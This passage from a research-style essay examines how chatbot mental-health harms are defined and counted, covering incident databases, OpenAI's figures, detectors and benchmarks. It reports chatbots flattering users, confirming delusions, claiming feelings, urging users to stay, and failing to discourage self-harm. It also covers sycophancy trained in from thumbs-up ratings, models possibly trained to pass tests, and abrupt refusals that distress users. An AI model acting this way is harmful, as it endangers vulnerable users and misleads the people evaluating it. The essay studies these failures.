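For psychosis, the case for general causation is plausible but weak. Hill meant his questions for an association that researchers had already established, and nobody has shown that chatbot users develop psychosis more often than similar people who don't use chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covered 119 articles and found that the ones about psychosis propose possible links. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Chat logs and case reports do support a mechanism, though. It also takes less evidence to show that chatbots worsen existing delusions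 than to show that they make healthy people psychotic. A trial that helped patients with a history of psychosis stop using chatbots could test whether chatbots worsen delusions without exposing anyone to extra danger.

The evidence on loneliness and dependence should be judged separately. There is good evidence that a warmer chatbot makes people more attached to it, but no trial has shown that this leads to dependence serious enough to disrupt someone's life. The evidence that chatbots increase loneliness is moderate at best. Zhao and colleagues' trial supports a small increase from ordinary use of AI assistants, but other trials found that loneliness fell or didn't change, and the correlations between loneliness and heavy use could largely reflect lonely people seeking company.

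There is strong evidence that a sycophantic reply can make someone more confident of being right, and less willing to make amends, than a critical reply would. The evidence for lasting damage, such as the tenant's refusal to listen to anyone who corrected him, is much weaker. A trial could test for such damage by having participants use a flattering or a neutral chatbot for several weeks, then hear from a friend who had good evidence that they were wrong. The researchers would record how many people in each group changed their minds.

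## How much does the number of cases depend on the definition?

Journalists, companies and regulators count cases without waiting for trials, and their totals depend heavily on what they count. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in 2024 and 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm by an American user. For 2025, one source gave 4 cases, another gave between 10,014 and 110,025, and their own estimate was about 4 million.

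### Two databases of news reports

The two smaller figures come from public databases of AI incidents, which consist mostly of news stories. Contributors send reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles.

| What the figure counts | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
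|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms that a language model estimated from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Harms in the OECD monitor without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

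Both of the AI Incident Database's matches for 2024 were suicides of individuals. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six concerned individuals, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave bad replies, and three were stories about a general problem. Two of the general stories produced almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. Neither measures how many people a chatbot hurt, since a user can mention suicidal thoughts and get a good answer. The number of matches concerning individuals rose from two in 2024 to six in 2025.

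The OECD monitor has the opposite problem of counting one event several times. It groups articles about an event only if they appear within four days of each other, so a death that newspapers cover again when the family sues can count as two incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from the 77 entries for 2025, three cases remained, with four harms in total.

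Numbers this small can't establish a trend. The team's procedure for incident databases is to draw no conclusion if either year has fewer than three matches, and the AI Incident Database had two for 2024. The team still notes that the databases point in the same direction as its main estimate, but this is weak support because the main estimate also relies on OpenAI's figures about suicidal users.

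### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting every count with a question in a fixed form, which they call SORT. It specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (what to count) and the timeframe. In their case study, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is the chatbot encouraging or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

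Small changes to the definition can greatly change the number of cases. In the Stanford-led study of 19 chat logs, about 10% of the cases where users expressed suicidal thoughts would count if the definition covered only encouragement of self-harm, and 44% would count if it also covered failures to discourage self-harm or suggest help. The physics case would not count under either definition because it didn't involve self-harm.

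The question also separates harm from exposure, which a raw count of news stories mixes together:

**Recorded cases = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded**

A count can rise because more people use chatbots, because chatbots have become more dangerous, or because a larger share of the harm gets into the records. The last can have a large effect. Before a harm appears in a database, somebody has to detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the people who run the database have to find the report and judge it relevant. If a case has an even chance of passing each of these six stages, one in 64 will get in. If the chance at each stage rises to 60%, about three times as many will get in, even if no more people are hurt.

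Sudden, dramatic harms in English-speaking countries are the most likely to pass all six stages. The case of the student who gradually stopped ringing her brother would probably fail at the first stage, because nobody would have noticed anything to report.

### What OpenAI counts as a sign

Mengesha and colleagues found no complete public record of these conversations, so they relied on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the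 time. The percentages represent about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some people counted in more than one group.

A sign is something in a conversation that OpenAI's detection system flags. It isn't a diagnosis or evidence that ChatGPT caused anything. A man who has had suicidal plans for years and mentions them to ChatGPT is counted even if ChatGPT persuades him to call his doctor. The emotional category comes closest to describing a harm, since it covers attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. But it counts potential signs of this, and OpenAI did not check whether users had lost friendships.

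OpenAI also accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. When a condition is rare, false positives can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose that 350 of every million users are psychotic or manic in a given week and that the system flags 90% of them, or 315 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.04% of everybody else, that adds about 400 people. The reported share would be about 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's, but most of the people flagged would be neither psychotic nor manic. The system will also miss people who are ill but don't write about it, so the true number could be higher or lower than the estimate.

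The count also depends on the timeframe. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could range from 0.15% if they are the same people every week to 7.8% if they are different people every week.

### From signs to 4 million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate in three steps:

1. **Users.** They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They scaled this up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and kept the 18% who live in the United States. This gave 34 million weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end.
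2. **Exposure.** They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** They assumed that the chatbot responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose about 1.7-fold while exposure rose threefold, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The framework's term for this pattern is "mitigating". The pattern is "escalating" if harm per exposure rises and exposure doesn't fall. Total harm can still grow under a mitigating pattern, and here the estimated number of bad conversations rose by 1.6 million.

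The 4 million figure is a count of conversations. Someone who confided in a chatbot once a week would account for 52 of them in a year, so the total could in principle come from as few as 77,000 people. A bad reply also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was harmed.

The 60% is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, and the company warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says undesired replies in sensitive situations have "extremely low prevalence" but gives no figure. The tests also count as an error any reply that falls short of OpenAI's guidelines, not only replies that fail to discourage self-harm. If the true rate in 2024 was 6%, the estimate for that year would be 240,000 conversations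 rather than 2.4 million.

The trend is more reliable than the totals. If the tests exaggerated the failure rate by the same factor in both years, the percentage change would be unaffected. OpenAI's data from real conversations also support part of the improvement. The assumed failure rate fell by 60% between the August and October versions of GPT-5, and OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in live use.

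The evidence for the earlier improvement is weaker. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations about suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, an earlier default model, while the assumed rates imply 87% fewer. If the reduction were 52%, harm per conversation would have fallen by roughly 20% to 30% between 2024 and 2025, instead of 44%.

### Do OpenAI's rates hold for other chatbots?

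The estimate assumes that users of other chatbots are as likely as ChatGPT users to discuss suicide, and that those chatbots respond badly as often as ChatGPT does. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide important differences. Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, many of them teenagers, and its characters tended to agree with users.

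An error in the first assumption would have a limited effect on the totals because ChatGPT accounted for most of the traffic. If nobody discussed suicide with other chatbots, the exposure estimate would fall by about 25% to 40%. If such conversations were three times as common elsewhere, the estimate would rise by about 50% to 80%. Both errors would be large, but much smaller than the possible tenfold error in the rate of bad replies.

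The research organisation Transluce published some evidence on the second assumption in August 2026. It tested 77 model variants from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. It found that newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. This is worrying for companion apps because role-play is much of what they offer.

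The tests support the assumption that other companies' models also improved, but not that they improved at the same time or by the same amount as OpenAI's. Given the team's other assumptions, harm per conversation across the whole market would still have fallen by a little under 30% even if no other chatbot had improved during 2025, so the downward trend doesn't depend on every company having matched OpenAI.

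### How much confidence does the trend deserve?

Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. They judged that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They calculated the weights by simulating many combinations of figures, mostly within those ranges.

Under their formulas, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the simulations, rises in about 14% and barely changes in the rest. The published weights are more conservative because the method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and treats only the difference as classifiable. The 31.6% therefore reflects disagreement among the simulations and is not the probability that nothing changed.

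The weights are only as accurate as the judgments used to set them. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, the same formulas would make the trend about 73% unclassifiable. That figure would be too high if the same mistake affected both years, because the simulation treats each year's errors as independent and doesn't allow them to cancel.

### Later figures measure different things

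OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new figures for the share of users showing each of the three kinds of sign. If 0.15% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave a newer figure in July. Before releasing the model, the company had it rewrite the last reply in a sample of past conversations. The company predicted that replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from 0.03% of conversation turns to 0.02%. This can't be compared with the 2025 figure of 0.07%, which is the share of users whose messages showed signs of psychosis or mania and doesn't measure how the model replied.

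Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's average and adds that less than 2% of teenage users talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. If the danger comes from long sessions, counting every teenage user as exposed would greatly understate the risk to that small group.

### Official definitions

Governments and database editors also disagree about what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD counts an event only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to a listed harm, such as harm to people's health. It classes events that could plausibly lead to an incident as "hazards". A safety test in which a chatbot encourages self-harm would be a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the AI Incident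 Database recorded such tests alongside deaths.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not specify whether "health" includes mental health, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does include it. Once signatories know that their model was involved, they have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to mental or physical health. They must report even if they only reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm.

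Few chatbot injuries are likely to become public through the Act's reporting duties, which apply to high-risk AI systems and to the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A companion app that runs on another company's model may fall into neither category. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the definition leaves out many harms most people would consider serious.

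California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to report deaths or injuries. The number of referrals is hard to interpret because an operator whose chatbot misses every sign of danger would report zero, while one with a careful chatbot could report thousands. One user could also account for many referrals, as Adam Raine would have if OpenAI's account is correct.

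| Definition | Required link to AI | Psychological harm | Relational harm | Epistemic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An allegation | Yes | Not named, but could qualify as harm to people | Not named, but could qualify as harm to people |
| OECD incident | AI directly or indirectly led to it | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| OECD hazard | AI could plausibly lead to it | Yes, as a risk | Not named | Not named |
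| EU AI Act | AI directly or indirectly led to it | Probably, if serious | Not named | Not named |
| EU code of practice | Reasonable suspicion | Yes, if serious | Not named | Not named |
| California SB 243 | None, since it counts referrals | Only through signs of suicidal thoughts | No | No |

The official reporting rules mostly leave out relational and epistemic harm. The JCOTS policy study defines "emotional and relational harms" much more broadly, as any negative outcomes from interactions with chatbots that affect people's psychological states, emotional conditions or social lives. This definition would include the estranged sister, but also a user who felt bad for one evening, because it sets no minimum severity.

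The woman in the physics case could be counted several times in one system and not at all in another. She could appear in the AI Incident Database if a newspaper reported her story and somebody submitted it. OpenAI's weekly figures might include her as a possible case of mania up to ten times, once for each week she spent talking to the chatbot. Under SB 243, the operator would have nothing to report about her unless the chatbot had referred her to a crisis service. Her nine days in hospital with delusions would probably be serious enough for the EU code, but the developer's 15 days to report them would start only if someone told it what had happened.

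## Can faulty chatbot behaviour be counted without proof of injury?

Most of these systems depend on somebody finding out what happened to the user, and often nobody does. The chatbot's replies are easier to examine, because the developer already has them. Several research teams therefore propose counting faulty replies, whether or not they hurt anyone. Similarly, a food inspector checks the temperature of a restaurant's fridge instead of tracing its customers to see who fell ill.

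| | Injury | No injury |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty behaviour** | A chatbot tells the woman in the physics case that her family fears her discovery, and she ends up in hospital. | A chatbot tells a man the same thing. He shows his equations to a colleague, who finds the mistake, and he drops the theory. |
| **No faulty behaviour** | A chatbot answers physics questions soberly until four every morning, and the user falls ill from lack of sleep. | A chatbot corrects a student's equation, and she goes to bed. |

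A harm count misses the top right cell, where the behaviour was faulty but injured nobody. It also misses any injury in the left column that nobody reports or connects to a chatbot. The top right cell could be very large. If flattery of this kind injured one recipient in 10,000, the other 9,999 would be there, and a developer that waited for injuries would learn about the fault very late. A count of faulty behaviour misses the bottom left cell, where someone was injured but the behaviour was not faulty.

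### Eight behaviours and a detector

Akpinar and colleagues chose eight behavioural risk factors that they could define narrowly and recognise from a single reply. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps the user spy on someone. Each definition has exceptions. For example, "I'm happy to help" doesn't count as a claim to have emotions.

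The team had little real data for training a detector, so it generated its own. It wrote prompts designed to provoke the eight behaviours, sent them to several commercial models and collected 47,062 usable replies. A language model checked each reply for each behaviour three times, and the majority answer became the label. One person then labelled 644 of the replies, making 2,959 judgments, and the language model's labels matched 92.4% of them.

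The best detector works in two stages. A lightweight statistical model picks out suspicious replies, and a language model confirms or rejects them. On replies held out for testing, averaged over the eight behaviours, about 86% of the detector's flags were correct by the human annotator's judgment (precision), and it caught about 76% of the instances the annotator had marked (recall).

There was only one annotator, so these figures measure agreement with that person's reading of the definitions. The detector was also trained on artificial conversations in which the behaviours were unusually common, so a larger share of its flags would probably be wrong in ordinary use. On real conversations with Replika, its precision fell to about 76%.

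The team also ran the detector on 6,237 replies from the chat logs of people who had reported delusional spirals. It flagged 14.9% of them, compared with 1.5% of about 10,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The difference is in the expected direction, but the 1.5% figure is doubtful. The detector flags a reply only if the language model also flags it, so its rate should not be higher than the language model's, yet the language model alone flagged only 0.4% of the same sample.

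In the delusion-related conversations, flagged behaviours came in clusters. After a chatbot asked a user to stay for the chatbot's sake, its next reply was about seven times as likely as an average reply to contain the same request. After a claim of emotion, the next reply was 3.6 times as likely as average to contain another. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply.

This gives some support for adding up detections over time, as Akpinar and colleagues argue. But they compared each reply with the average across 705 conversations, so a few intensely romantic conversations could produce clusters even if the behaviour were scattered at random within each one. Everyone in the sample had also reported harm, and flags might cluster just as much in the conversations of people who were not harmed.

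### A code of conduct for chatbots

*EUDAIMONIA* starts from a written code of conduct with three principles: a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect users' relationships with other people, and not prolong conversations beyond what the user needs. The researchers held two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists, then discussed the results with safety staff at several leading AI companies. They also drew on research into behaviours that make people like one another, such as flattery, agreement and sharing personal details.

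Lawyers in court cases over young users' suicides and sexual relationships with chatbots also contributed to the rules. They know the transcripts well, but they also have a stake in which behaviours people regard as dangerous. If ChatGPT breaks a rule that came partly from lawsuits over ChatGPT, that doesn't independently confirm the allegations in those lawsuits.

The team tested models against the code using 969 opening messages that users had sent to ChatGPT or that the team had adapted from real ones. A language model checked the replies for nine kinds of violation. Among 26 models, the violation rate ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3, which xAI had released 19 months earlier. The team selected messages that had already provoked violations from older models, so these are not rates for everyday use.

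The code prohibits flattery and going along with users' mistaken claims, so it would catch much of what the chatbot wrote in the physics case. Akpinar and colleagues' detectors would mostly miss it. But flattery is hard for a machine to judge. Pairs of human annotators agreed with each other on 90% of the flattery examples, while the main language-model judge agreed with them on only 70%.

Some of the other rules seem only distantly related to injury. For example, a chatbot breaks one by writing "we humans". An overall violation rate gives this the same weight as telling a lonely woman that the chatbot understands her better than her friends do, so the rates for individual rules are more useful.

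*DelusionEval* is more closely tied to real injuries, because its 589 conversation histories come from people who reported being injured. In replays of these conversations, GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 15.6% of its replies. The older GPT-4o did so in about 50%. The original replies showed such behaviour in 86% of cases, but that comparison is biased against the original chatbots because the researchers had picked those passages for showing the behaviour.

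Most replays used 20 messages or fewer. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Short tests may therefore make chatbots look safer than they are for people who have long conversations with them. *DelusionEval* warns that a good score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

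### What users liked

Sharma and colleagues made this kind of count on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They had a language model rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a delusion would count as severe. The model rated about one conversation in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily.

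The model's ratings are approximate. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, the model's rating could still be "severe" where a person's would be "moderate".

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users typically regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, often because it didn't sound like them. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out.

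The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings were above average for conversations with the potential to distort and for those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. This makes sense, because people don't notice that they are deluded the way they notice an embarrassing message to an ex. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss the delusions.

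The ratings cover whole conversations, so some users may have liked a different part. Still, they are a good reason to examine replies directly.

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores replies according to what people are likely to prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited bad replies and picked the replies that a standard preference model scored highest. This changed the share of bad replies very little, so training with that model probably wouldn't remove them.

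### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model without proof that it had injured anyone. The company had released the model, an update to GPT-4o, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, so they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

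The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the pre-launch tests measured it. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

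The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Based on these results, the company launched the update despite the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI used thumbs ratings as one of the signals to train the update. The ratings also played a part in its approval, because they are one of the measures OpenAI uses when it tries a new model on a small group. If users reward flattery, a trial that relies on their ratings is unlikely to reveal that a model has become too flattering.

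Neither account identifies an injured user. OpenAI cited possible risks to mental health and the danger of over-reliance, but it acted because the model was not behaving as the company intended, which is an alignment failure. It also promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or testers' impressions.

Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o was easy because it still existed. But comparing two versions shows only which is worse. Most of the chats in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* were with some version of GPT-4o, so restoring an earlier one did not guarantee safety.

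### Is the behaviour dangerous?

A fridge thermometer is useful because scientists have separately established that bacteria multiply in warm food. Nobody has established that people whose chatbots claim to have feelings fall ill more often than similar people whose chatbots don't. The study of 19 chat logs can't establish this, because it had no comparison group. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, by members of the same team, nevertheless recommends rules against excessive sycophancy and claims of sentience.

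Some chatbot behaviours are faults whatever they lead to. A chatbot that claims to have grown up with a sister has told the user something false, and one that helps a man track his ex-girlfriend has helped him wrong her. A developer doesn't need injury statistics before fixing either. The evidence of danger is also stronger for some behaviours than for others. For example, experiments have shown that flattering replies can make people surer that they are in the right, at least for a short time.

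These replies justify counting and correcting alignment failures, but not calling the total a number of harms, so the 76,000 conversations a day in the Claude example are not a count of daily injuries.

### When is warmth harmless?

A chatbot that writes "I missed you" probably poses a different risk to a thirteen-year-old with no friends than to a novelist who has asked it to play a character. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots made adults more attached without any detectable effect on their emotional health, so counting all warmth as a danger would be a mistake.

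Role-play also makes the detectors less reliable. When Akpinar and colleagues had a language model judge the Replika conversations, it flagged 26.7% of the replies as claims to have a body. About three-quarters of the flagged replies contained actions between asterisks, a common way of writing stage directions in role-play, so the model may have mistaken fiction for literal claims.

*EUDAIMONIA* deals with this by treating each rule as a default that an informed adult can override, for example by asking for role-play. That seems right for the novelist. It works less well for someone like the participant in the Stanford-led study who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the character was sentient. A request for role-play is weak evidence that the user still thinks of it as a game months later.

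Akpinar and colleagues look for repeated flags and don't treat a single one as evidence of harm. But a novelist who asks a chatbot to play a character could collect hundreds of flags in an afternoon. Their detectors examine only the chatbot's replies, partly to protect privacy, so they can't detect whether a user is thirteen or hasn't slept for two days. A developer could keep much of that privacy and still record a few facts with each flag, such as the user's age group, the length of the session and whether the user had asked the chatbot to play a character.

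Context matters less in judging some behaviours, so counting them takes the least interpretation. Outside fiction, for example, a chatbot should probably never encourage a suicidal user to harm himself or confirm a paranoid user's belief that his neighbours are spying on him.

### Training to the test

Once a measure matters, developers may train their models to score well on it without making them safer. The GPT-4o update was partly an example, since the model was trained on thumbs ratings, which were supposed to measure whether a reply was good.

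*EUDAIMONIA* published its opening messages in May 2026. The two models with the lowest violation rates, Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, came out that September, so their developers could have trained on those messages. To test for this, *EUDAIMONIA* used 229 longer conversations that had been kept secret. The same two models did best, violating 20.1% and 24.0% of the checks, so their improvement wasn't limited to the public messages.

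Other models did much worse on the hidden conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were among the better models on the opening messages, but both violated more than half of the checks in the longer conversations. A model's first reply is therefore a limited guide to how it behaves later. Both models came out before the team published its questions, so neither can have trained on those questions.

Keeping the test questions secret also doesn't prevent a developer from training a model to the published rules. The model could learn never to write "I missed you" and still praise bad physics in more careful language. Researchers can make this harder by regularly replacing their hidden tests and having people read some of the replies that pass. But they can't know whether a better score means safer users unless they also measure what happens to the users.

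### How to validate a risk factor

Akpinar and colleagues call for research that links chatbot behaviour over time to independent assessments of users. A study could recruit several thousand heavy users who agree to share their logs. Interviewers who hadn't seen the logs would ask about sleep, work, relationships and unusual beliefs at the start and every three months for a year. The researchers would check, for example, whether people whose chatbots often promised to agree with them declined more than others who had started out in similar health.

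The sample would have to include many users who were doing well. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* recommends that companies share anonymised data on borderline conversations that didn't lead to reported harm, which would help show how they differ from harmful ones.

A link in such a study could still be misleading, because a user who is already becoming ill may prompt a sycophantic chatbot to give more grandiose replies. To rule this out, researchers would need to vary the chatbot's behaviour themselves.

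The earlier idea of randomly assigning consenting users to a more or a less sycophantic model would work for any single behaviour, as long as the two versions were otherwise as similar as possible. Companies already have much of the infrastructure, because they routinely test new versions on some users before general release. They would need to follow both groups for a year instead of looking only at ratings and usage.

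Suppose 3% of heavy users suffered a serious decline in their work, sleep or relationships with the current version, and removing the behaviour would cut this to 2%. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial on psychosis would need far more, because psychosis is less common than these problems. If a trial of at least 3,800 people per group found that both groups did equally well, the behaviour might still be dishonest or irritating, but it would no longer belong on a list of risk factors.

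## What does it cost to count too many cases or too few?

Until somebody runs such trials, people will have to judge cases without knowing what caused them, and some of those judgments will be wrong. A lonely man could lose a companion that was doing him good because of a false positive, or a dangerous model could stay in use for another year because of a false negative. How much evidence to require depends partly on which mistake is worse.

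### A threshold from two costs

Suppose that *p* is the probability that a chatbot caused the harm in a particular case, C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Anyone who counts the case has a probability of 1 − *p* of being wrong, so the expected cost of counting it is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Anyone who leaves it out has a probability *p* of being wrong, at an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Counting is the cheaper choice when:

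(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN). The rule is therefore to count the case when:

***p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

| Relative costs | Count the case if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 0.5 |
| A miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm | 0.1 |
| A false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss | 0.9 |

The first row corresponds to the "more likely than not" standard in civil courts. The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91.

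Suppose two doctors read the file of the woman in the physics case and agree on a probability of 0.3. One thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so he counts her. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so he doesn't. They agree about the current evidence, though more evidence about her might lead them to the same decision.

### Do costs belong in science?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the consequences of a mistake have to affect whether a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

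The philosopher Heather Douglas defends a broader version of this view in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She defines inductive risk as the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and credits the term to Carl Hempel.

Richard Jeffrey made the main objection in 1956. He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. On his view, a researcher would report a probability of 0.3 for the woman's case, and a court or a hospital would then decide how to act based on how bad it judged each kind of error to be.

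Douglas replies that scientists face the same problem before they have a probability to report, when they choose methods and describe their data. She draws on research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a danger. Researchers who read chat logs have to make similar choices. "My family doesn't understand my work" could be part of a delusion or an ordinary complaint, and how they classify it affects any probability they calculate later.

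Jeffrey's advice is still good for anyone who publishes a count. A register that gave a probability for each case would be more useful than a bare total, because readers who weigh overcounting and undercounting differently could apply their own thresholds. His objection also identifies a real danger, which is that people may report a probability of 0.3 as 0.6 because missing a case would be terrible. The harm of a miss can justify acting on a probability of 0.3 without inflating it.

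### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a company screens 100,000 conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its detector catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 flags are right, or about 7%. The detector rarely flags a harmless conversation, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Under the threshold rule, acting on a flag alone makes sense only if a miss is more than about 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm (999/80).

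The company could run a second, independent check of the same accuracy on the flagged conversations. It would also flag 64 of the 80 harmful ones and about 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so 86% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the company would miss 36 harmful conversations instead of 20. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both checks may wrongly flag the same piece of fiction.

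It could also screen a group where harm is more common, such as people who have talked to the AI past 3 a.m. every night for a week. If 1 in 20 of their conversations were harmful, about 81% of the original detector's flags would be correct. But screening only this group would miss harm to everyone else.

### Chatbots that back away

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the chatbot does next. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience refusals, one user said he had told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him more than several had when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side, and he wondered what would happen to the information he had given it.

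Others described shame, or the feeling of losing a friend. One clinician thought that a bare crisis number could make a person feel that the AI was "hanging up on them". The clinicians still generally favoured referring people to human help, because they thought the chatbot's replies were too unpredictable in a crisis. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that the advice was right.

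The study surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, and it drew mainly on negative reports, so it can't show how common these reactions are. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call such injuries "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They argue by analogy with therapy, where ending treatment suddenly can amount to abandonment. The mechanism they propose is plausible, but their article is a viewpoint with no new data, and how often this harm occurs hasn't been measured.

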